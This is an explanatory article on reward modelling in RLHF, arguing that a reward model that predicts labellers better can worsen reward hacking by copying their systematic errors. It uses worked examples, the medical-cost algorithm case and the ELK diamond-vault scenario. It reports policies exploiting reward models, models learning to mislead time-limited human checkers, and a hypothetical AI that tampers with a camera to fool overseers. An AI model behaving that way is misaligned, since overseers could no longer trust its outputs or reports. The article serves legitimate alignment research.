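# When a better reward model makes reward exploitation worse

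## How reward models are trained and exploited

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer or action a numerical score to estimate how favourably people would judge it. Developers use reward models to train other AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps: collecting judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system being trained is called the policy, and whoever supplies the judgements is called a labeller. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking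 in the Era of Large Models*, also cover a variant in which another language model does the judging, so the reward reflects that model's blind spots instead of a person's.

The reward model's scores stand in for an intended target, such as whether an answer is correct and useful. The model imperfectly predicts labellers' judgements, which are themselves imperfect measures of that target. A reward model that predicts labellers better often yields a better policy. But if labellers err in regular ways, the more accurate model can also reproduce more of their errors, and a policy trained hard on its scores can end up worse. Few experiments test this possibility directly, and several that seem to show it have other explanations.

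### From a labeller's choice to a score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" to illustrate the quirks of reward models. One answer begins, "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." Another reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The first answer names a specific effect and what follows from it, while the second makes four broad claims without explaining any of them.

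A labeller sees the two answers side by side. Suppose this labeller is in a hurry and picks the broad one because it seems to cover more ground. The developers store both answers, record which one the labeller picked, and collect many thousands more such choices on other questions.

The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction: developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r. An old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to choices:

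P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

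Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers until the predicted percentages match the observed ones. If 73 out of 100 labellers pick the broad answer about exercise over the specific one, the best-fitting reward model scores the broad answer one point higher.

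This calculation doesn't take into account which answer is more useful, so the reward model would have been fitted in the same way if the 73 labellers had picked the better answer. Casper and colleagues note that the data record what people approved of, not what benefited them, and that the reward model has no other source.

Developers test a reward model on labellers' choices it has not seen, and the share it predicts correctly measures its label accuracy. Even a perfect model of the labellers would miss a fair number of individual choices, because labellers disagree; Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% between labellers, or between labellers and researchers. Target accuracy is a separate quantity that measures how well the reward model's ranking matches the intended target, and the two can move in opposite directions.

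### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which doesn't change the language model. The system draws N answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used, though recent theoretical work has called it vulnerable to exploitation.

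Suppose that one in ten of the model's answers about exercise is broad, and that the reward model scores every broad answer above every specific one. A single draw is then broad 10% of the time. If we draw several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, it is broad 34% of the time with 4 draws, 81% with 16, and more than 99% with 64. The increase comes entirely from selection, since the language model has not changed.

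Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without any restraint this often ends in nonsensical text, as Casper and colleagues note, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise becomes:

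average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log(trained policy's probability for the answer / starting policy's probability for it) over answers the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the trained policy often writes text that the starting policy would almost never write. The constant β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular restraint, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

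We can solve the example by hand if the policy has only two possible answers. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the broad answer starts at 10% and scores one point higher than the other, its probability rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and 94% at β = 0.2. A smaller β, like a larger N, means more optimisation pressure.

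So a reward lead that represented a 73–27 split among labellers can become a 94–6 split in the policy's outputs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a point about flattery that also applies here: optimisation can enlarge a bias without creating it, so the bias must originate somewhere in the learned reward.

### Two sources of undeserved score

Reward exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means gaining score in ways that do not serve the intended target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A stand-in reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the stand-in reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores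 higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the latter is worth twice as much to the owner.

They also proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two rewards can avoid this problem only if one of them is constant. Exploitation is therefore possible almost everywhere, but it won't necessarily happen, because a policy may never reach the region where the rankings disagree, especially under mild optimization.

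When a policy does reach that region, true reward typically rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the turning point, for best-of-N and similar methods, as the threshold beyond which true reward drops while the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the decline over-optimisation. Researchers have measured it mostly with a fixed model in place of the labellers. Lambert points out that over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy does get better at earning the score, which is the wrong objective.

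But wrong in what way? Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three rewards: the true one (is the answer correct?), the human one (does a person with limited time judge it correct?), and the training one (what does the automatic stand-in for that person give it?). The undeserved part of a score then splits into two pieces:

training − true = (training − human) + (human − true)

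The first bracket contains estimation error, the reward model's failure to predict the labellers. Suppose labellers would notice, if asked, that the broad answer about exercise says little. The reward model might still score it highly, because broad answers usually won in the training data and hardly any of them were this empty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as distribution shift, in which optimisation leads the policy to styles and loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Lambert mentions a crude case in which policies repeat rare word fragments that happen to raise the score.

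More labels and more capacity (the complexity of the patterns a model can represent, which usually grows with its number of parameters) should reduce this kind of error. Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs should also help, since labellers will mark the empty answer down and the next reward model will learn from that. These improvements are reasonable to expect but not guaranteed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates the risk of exploitation as high for any policy that trains on a learned reward model. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with correct labels and unlimited data, and that some of them generalise badly. They consider this a fundamental limitation.

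The other bracket is labelling error. The labellers themselves overrate the broad answer, so a reward model that scores it highly is predicting their judgements correctly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a feature that the preference data reward although it has no intrinsic tie to acceptability, and α is the weight on q. An appendix gives a case with two possible answers in which training lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers, even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability beforehand. Collecting new labels does not correct this kind of error, because the labellers approve of the policy's answers again. Extra capacity may even hurt if the error follows a subtle pattern that a smaller reward model would have missed.

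Either error can produce a policy that writes only broad answers, so you can't tell from its output alone which one is at work. You can tell by showing the answers to the labellers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something close to this with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and counted how often a reward model's choice differed from the human majority. The reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time on vague answers and on needless jargon, which is worse than chance, and about 15% of the time on answers laid out as lists.

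The preference for vague answers, such as the broad one about exercise, seems to come mostly from the reward models and not from hurried people. The reward models also favoured lists, but so did people, and whether that is an error depends on the question, since a list is sometimes the most useful form for an answer. The judges in the study were not the people who labelled the training data, so part of the mismatch in all these figures may reflect a difference between the two groups.

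A check without human evaluation can miss labelling errors entirely. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This divergence reveals mistakes specific to one reward model. But if labellers had made the same mistake throughout both halves, a policy that exploited it would have scored higher on both reward models, and the comparison would not have revealed the problem.

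### Three questions for every case

The concern about better reward models is a concern about labelling error. A case shows the effect in full only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the reward model predict labels better?
2. Did the outcome on the intended target get worse?
3. Was faithful reproduction of labelling errors the cause?

Published cases rarely include answers to all three questions, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues is typical. They trained a language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. After training, the share of answers approved by people who had three minutes to check each one rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

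The experiment does not test how a reward model's label accuracy affects exploitation. That would require at least two reward models, one demonstrably better at predicting held-out labels, and policies trained on each under similar optimisation pressure. If the pressure differed, a worse outcome might only mean that one policy had been optimised harder.

Answering the second question requires a measure that does not come from the labellers. Wen and colleagues used an answer key that several readers had settled without a time limit. By that key, the policy stopped improving but did not get worse. If they had counted only approvals, training would have looked like a success.

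Approval rose among real people as well as in the reward model's scores, so at least some of what the policy exploited was a weakness that people share with the reward model. This is good evidence that labelling error contributed. It doesn't show whether a reward model with higher label accuracy would have worsened the exploitation or reduced it by removing some estimation error.

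## Accuracy about the labels and accuracy about the target

Suppose a policy writes three answers to the same question. By the intended target, A is worth 10 points, B is worth 6, and C, which is wrong, is worth 0. But C is polished, and labellers who read it quickly give it 9. They give 7 to A and 5 to B.

Two reward models are trained on these labellers' scores. A coarse one learns only some of the labellers' bias toward polish and gives C a 6. A fine one copies all three of their scores.

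| Answer | True value | Labellers' score | Coarse reward model | Fine reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The labellers rank the three answers C, A, B from best to worst. The fine model gives the same order, so it matches them on all three pairs and its label accuracy is 3/3. The coarse model reverses A and C, so its label accuracy is 2/3. The true order is A, B, C. The coarse model gets only the pair B and C wrong, so its target accuracy is also 2/3. The fine model gets only the pair A and B right, so its target accuracy is 1/3.

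Best-of-3 with the coarse model returns A, worth 10. With the fine model it returns C, worth 0. Picking an answer at random would average 5.33, so here a perfect model of the labellers is worse than no reward model.

The coarse model succeeds because it scores C three points lower than the labellers do, and this estimation error happens to cancel a third of their nine-point labelling error. Estimation errors don't usually help in this way. Another coarse model might score the answers 4, 5 and 9. It would also predict two of the labellers' three choices, but its target accuracy would be zero, because it would have learned their full preference for polish and ranked A and B in the wrong order. So a weak reward model's target accuracy depends on which part of the labellers' judgement it has failed to learn, and can't be inferred from its label accuracy alone.

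### A general model

The same comparison works for a large population of answers if we write the reward model's score as a sum:

score = t + c·b + e

Here t is the answer's value on the intended target, b is the systematic labelling error, c is how much of that error the reward model has learned, and e is estimation error. The labellers' score is t + b. Assume for now that t, b and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Random labelling error has no pattern to learn, but in a limited dataset it makes the reward model's estimates less precise, so its effect is included in e rather than in a separate term.

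Let t and b each have variance 1, so that the labellers' errors vary as much as the quality of the answers. The coarse reward model has learned none of the labelling error (c = 0) but has estimation error with Var(e) = 0.5. The fine model has learned all of the labelling error (c = 1) and has no estimation error.

The coarse model's score and the labellers' score have only t in common, so their covariance is 1. Their variances are 1.5 and 2, so their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. The fine model's score has a correlation of 1 with the labellers' score, but its correlation with the target is lower than the coarse model's, at 1/√2 = 0.71 compared with 1/√1.5 = 0.82.

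Two normal variables with correlation ρ order a random pair the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. If labellers always choose the answer they score higher, these figures mean that label accuracy rises from 70% to 100% while target accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. Best-of-N with N = 100 therefore raises each ingredient by an average of 2.51 times its covariance with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation. With the coarse model, the chosen answer is better than average by 2.51 × 0.82 = 2.05 on the target and carries no extra labelling error. With the fine model, the target gain is only 1.77, and the chosen answer also carries 1.77 of labelling error.

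If developers asked the labellers to compare the results, however, the labellers would report a large improvement. Their score is t + b, which puts the coarse model's choices 2.05 above average and the fine model's 3.55 above.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) analyse almost the same model, but with a single noise term in place of b and e. They show that the real share of any gain in score is Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(noise)). In the example above, this share is two thirds for the coarse model and one half for the fine one. One noise term is enough for this calculation because selection on the score works the same way whatever the source of the undeserved part. The two sources need to be separated when developers try to improve the reward model, because better training shrinks e and may enlarge c.

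### When the finer model does worse

For any N, the gain on the target is:

target gain = m × Var(t) / √(Var(t) + c²Var(b) + Var(e))

where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Only the last two terms under the root differ between reward models trained on the same labels. The finer model therefore gives a worse outcome exactly when

rise in c²Var(b) > fall in Var(e)

In the example, c²Var(b) rises by 1 and Var(e) falls by 0.5, so the fine model does worse. If the coarse model instead has much more estimation error, with Var(e) = 2, its correlation with the labels drops to 0.41 and its correlation with the target to 0.58, and best-of-100 gains only 1.45. The fine model is unchanged and still gains 1.77, so it now does better. Its labelling error is as large as before, but smaller than the estimation error it replaces.

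Label accuracy rises in both comparisons, so a developer who tracks only this measure can't distinguish them. Checking the condition requires Var(b), which the developer can't determine from the labels alone.

A reward model won't normally jump from c = 0 to c = 1. Suppose instead that it learns the labelling error steadily while its estimation error shrinks steadily, from the coarse model of the first comparison to the fine one:

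| c | Var(e) | Correlation with labels | Correlation with target | Target gain, best-of-100 | Labelling error selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 2.09 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The target gain rises slightly and then falls. Because c is squared in the condition, the first part of the labelling error does little harm and the last part does the most. If real reward models followed this path, experiments on small models would show that improvement helps, but the result would not carry over to larger ones. Real models may not follow it, though. A small reward model might learn a crude and obvious error first, such as a preference for long answers, and further training would then mostly remove estimation error.

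More optimisation pressure widens the coarse model's lead over the fine one, from 0.17 when selecting among 10 answers to 0.35 when selecting among 1,000. But both models' target gains keep growing with the number of answers, so selecting with the fine model is still better than no selection.

Why, then, did the fine model in the three-answer example do worse than a random pick? The general model assumed that labelling error is independent of quality, and in that example it isn't: the worst answer has by far the largest error in its favour. If t and b can be correlated, the target gain with c = 1 and no estimation error becomes proportional to Var(t) + Cov(t, b). It is negative only if

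Cov(t, b) < −Var(t)

This condition is hard to meet, because the labellers' errors have to vary more than the true values do and favour bad answers so strongly that the labellers' scores correlate negatively with true value. Labellers who are only careless, or who have a bias unrelated to quality, would not satisfy it. The three answers meet the condition because the covariance between true value and error (−20.9) is larger in magnitude than the variance in true value (16.9).

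The condition holds only for this Gaussian model, and real reward models depart from it. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each one in turn as the gold reward model (the one treated as correct) and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins. When a stand-in agreed with the gold model more often on test pairs, the policy optimized against that stand-in tended to get higher scores from the gold model. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

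But stand-ins with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. With one choice of gold model, the gold score also fell noticeably under heavy selection for nearly every stand-in, which can't happen in the Gaussian model with independent noise. The researchers suggest that more complicated kinds of error were involved. Their experiment shows that even target accuracy, averaged over a fixed set of test pairs, only loosely predicts what happens when a policy optimises the score. It doesn't test the condition above, because they corrupted the labels at random and measured accuracy against the gold model itself.

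### Which labelling errors a reward model can learn

A mistake belongs in b if it survives averaging over many labels, and otherwise only adds to e. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from psychology and survey research that helps separate the two. They write each label as the true value plus three errors, which come from the item, the labeller and the occasion. A labeller with no medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, while a tired one may mark a claim about Venus correctly one day and wrongly the next. The researchers fitted their model to a dataset in which several people had labelled the same pairs of sentences, and found evidence for all three sources.

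Errors specific to one occasion mostly average out. A labeller's personal blind spots also average out if the other labellers have different ones, but they remain if all the labellers share a background or follow the same flawed instructions. Errors caused by the item itself remain whenever they push most labellers the same way, as C's polish did. The reward model can learn any remaining error that correlates with something visible in the text.

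Even errors that depend on the occasion can survive if the occasions resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no direct evidence for this, and their figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias. Suppose that 20% of labels come from stressed labellers, and that stress raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47 in favour of the validating answer.

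With 100 labels on such pairs, the sampling error is about 5 points, which hides the shift, but with 10,000 labels it is half a point and the shift is easy to detect. More data therefore reduces estimation error but also exposes the labelling error, so a better-trained reward model may also become better at reproducing the labelling error.

The fitted reward model gives the validating answer an extra lead of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. This lead is tiny, but optimisation enlarges it, as it did the broad answer's lead in the exercise example. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the validating answer 77% of the time if it would otherwise have given it half the time.

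Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider the case where labellers in the same office make correlated errors. With clusters of 200 people and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 labellers provide about as much independent information as 48. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. A company could hire many more people through the same contractor and still get labels with the same bias.

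Not every learnable error gives a policy something to exploit. Best-of-N compares answers to the same question, so Var(b) in the condition is the variance of b among the answers the policy can write to that question. If all of them receive the same undeserved bonus, the ranking doesn't change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one of its examples, faulty tests for short programming problems inflated the reward, but the undeserved part did not grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems did not change.

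Errors of this kind can still do harm. The same review cites experiments in which the answer key contained wrong answers drawn from the model's typical mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

### More information about a flawed label

The Gaussian model assumes that the fine reward model learns the labelling error. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show how the same divergence can arise when a model receives one more piece of accurate information. They study software that estimates whether someone will offend again. Its developers want to predict crime, but they can observe only arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.

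They simulated people who each had a level of offending and an arrest record in two periods, and who lived in neighbourhoods that the police watched more or less closely. A simple model predicted later arrests from earlier arrests alone, and a complex model also used the neighbourhood. The complex model predicted later arrests better in every version of the simulation, but it predicted later offending worse than the simple model where neighbourhood had little influence on offending.

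For example, two people may have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. It takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably offended less. They are therefore less likely than the other to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. The complex model correctly learns that the neighbourhood raises the chance of arrest. Anyone who reads its output as a forecast of crime will raise their estimate of this person's risk of offending when they should lower it.

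Their general result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Suppose a model makes the best possible prediction of the flawed label Y′ from some inputs X, and then from X and one extra input Z. If, among cases with the same X, the second prediction has zero or negative covariance with the true outcome Y, then adding Z cannot reduce the average squared error on Y, and it increases that error whenever it changes the prediction. When the second prediction is linear in Z, a simpler test is whether Z is related to Y and to Y′ in opposite directions once X is known. If it is, Z should be left out. An extra input can also increase the error without meeting these conditions.

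Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove the opposite result for random error. If the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra information generally improves predictions of both the label and the truth. The usual advice to give a model all available information is therefore sound when labelling errors have no pattern.

They repeated the comparison with records of 25,918 felony arrests in one large American county. The arrests were real, but nobody has a full record of crimes committed, so they simulated the offending under a range of assumptions. Developers of reward models often face the same difficulty. They can measure how an input relates to the label, but they have to guess in part how it relates to the target.

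The theorem shows that better prediction of a label can mean worse prediction of the target, even when the model is well built. But in the theorem, a more "complex" model is one with an additional input, whereas a larger reward model usually takes the same text as a smaller one and detects subtler patterns in it. Being able to detect a pattern that the smaller model can't is much like having an additional input, so the analogy is reasonable. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, though, because a small model isn't the best possible predictor from any fixed set of inputs.

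### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs

A widely used medical algorithm shows that accuracy about the labels can differ from accuracy about the target. American health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to find those patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one such product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The product's makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more to treat.

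The score was well calibrated for costs in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score was not well calibrated for health. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and at that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

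The gap came from the label. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but its predictions reproduced the difference. In the researchers' words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". In the notation above, t is the patient's need and t + b is the bill, so the labelling error b is negative for people who receive less care than they need.

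To isolate the effect of the label, they trained new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one had to predict. They then looked at the top 3% of patients by each predictor's scores:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
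| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost predictor was better at finding expensive patients but worse at finding sick ones. A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, but the researchers found the same racial gap in blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements.

The hospital selected the highest scorers, much as best-of-N does, but no policy was exploiting the score and patients did not change themselves to score higher. A systematic labelling error can therefore do serious damage even without an optimiser that exploits it. The table compares two labels, not a cruder and a finer predictor of the same label. It shows that accuracy about costs is different from accuracy about health, but not that improving the cost predictor would have made the selection of patients worse.

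Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) had already warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that algorithms trained on mismeasured health data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement. Fitting those data more closely does not remove the errors, and the repair in this case changed the label instead. The manufacturer first confirmed the problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same patients, inputs and training procedure as before.

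## The argument that a strong enough reward model learns the labeller

In the Gaussian model, a reward model could learn any share of the labelling error, from none of it (c = 0) to all of it (c = 1). Several AI safety researchers have argued that c will approach 1 as reward models get stronger, and that a strong policy will then exploit the errors. The argument has four premises:

1. Labellers make regular errors.
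2. The best possible prediction of their labels includes those errors.
3. A stronger learner gets closer to the best possible prediction.
4. Strong optimisation pushes a policy towards the answers with the highest predicted scores, and labellers' errors help to make those scores high.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the bleakest version in point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He says human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the theory that best predicts their ratings is a psychological one, which also predicts when they will mistakenly give high ratings. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned what determines those ratings, and then perfectly maximised it, would kill the raters.

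Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects wrong beliefs, because wrong beliefs lead to failed predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that fits all the training cases. This applies to reward models, because training never penalises them for accurately copying a labelling error.

### Which premises are empirical

The claim that labellers make regular errors is empirical and hard to dispute. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue about Yudkowsky's point, discusses everyday examples. In one, Wentworth imagines a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory, so anyone who rates the day from memory will overrate it.

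That the best prediction includes the errors is a mathematical result, given the usual training penalty. Suppose that labellers choose the worse of two answers 73% of the time, and let q be the reward model's predicted chance of that choice. The average penalty is

−0.73 log q − 0.27 log(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.73, where it equals 0.58. A reward model that favoured the better answer just as strongly would set q = 0.27 and have an average penalty of 1.04, so being right about quality raises its average penalty by 0.46 on such pairs. But this result applies only to the kinds of answers that labellers have judged. For an answer unlike any in the data, the score depends on how the reward model generalises, which the formula doesn't determine.

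A stronger learner usually gets closer to the best prediction on average, but this is an empirical tendency, and it doesn't determine which pairs the model improves on. A larger reward model might improve mainly on pairs that labellers judge well, which reduces estimation error and leaves c almost unchanged. The model is certain to have learned every labelling error only in the limit of a perfect fit. Experiments that train strong models on a weaker model's labels test what happens before that limit.

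The claim about optimisation is also empirical. It holds only if the policy can produce answers that labellers overrate enough to score them above good answers. In the Gaussian model with independent errors, harder optimisation never reduced the target gain, so the argument requires errors to be concentrated on bad answers that the policy can produce.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a policy can exploit a perfect model of the labellers, not that a weaker reward model would be safer. A policy can also exploit a weaker model's estimation errors, and none of the premises establishes which kind of error does more harm.

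### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices, in ways too complicated for people to follow. The system's predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, a reward model learns their judgements, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. This is much like best-of-N, with plans in place of answers.

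Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. If the videos from both kinds of plan look the same, people give them the same score, and so does a reward model that predicts people's scores perfectly. A search through enough plans may well find one that tampers with the camera.

Yet the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to know the answer, but they hope it will also answer correctly in situations they don't understand.

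Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of events into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), a follow-up from the same research group, compares their answers when the camera shows a diamond in both cases:

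| What has happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken it and hacked the camera | Yes | No |

As in the second premise, if the training labels contain even one case in which the video fooled people, the simulator fits them better than the other reporter does, because it makes the same mistake. With flawless labels, the two reporters fit equally well, and training could produce either. Christiano and colleagues worry mostly about this tie and consider labelling errors easier to solve. A simulator trained on flawless labels would still give wrong answers about the hacked camera, but it would not have learned them from labelling errors.

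Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose a vault's operator tries to fool an observer and also supplies the labels. The operator exploits software vulnerability number 9 out of 100, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and suspects nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 matches the operator's labels. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human.

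Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, rejecting a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. The vault example therefore shows how a highly accurate model of people could go wrong, but provides no evidence about how often training produces one.

### Why labels don't reveal which judgements are mistakes

If labellers' errors are regular, an AI system might be able to learn what they are and correct for them. Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, considers a version of this task with every practical obstacle removed. He assumes unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

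He considers this problem wide open. Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate them. To do better than the person, the system also needs a separate model of their mistakes, which he calls "the main affair". Making the model of the person more accurate doesn't help to build the model of their mistakes, because accuracy measures how well behaviour is predicted, and the good and bad parts of behaviour count equally.

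Most existing methods, including the Bradley–Terry model, treat mistakes as random deviations from the best choice. A bias that most labellers share isn't random, so the fitted model treats it as part of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour.

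The earlier example of three answers shows what this means for labels. Labellers scored A, B and C at 7, 5 and 9. These scores fit at least three accounts:

- The true values are 10, 6 and 0, and labellers overrate polish.
- The true values are 7, 5 and 9, and labellers make no mistakes.
- The true values are −7, −5 and −9, and labellers give high scores to what they want least.

A reward model trained on the scores can't distinguish between these accounts, and collecting more scores won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. They also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

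Choosing the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so the minimum is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour alone. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum, such as one in which people want to do exactly what they do and always succeed. Reversing every want in an account also leaves its length about the same in any reasonable programming language.

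They conjecture, but could not prove, that the realistic account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, people who had just seen the last digits of their social security numbers let those digits influence what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The theorem shows that no procedure can recover the target from behaviour without some further assumption about what people want or how they err. This removes one way of avoiding the problem, but it doesn't show that reward models learn labelling errors. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error works in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, but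 doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

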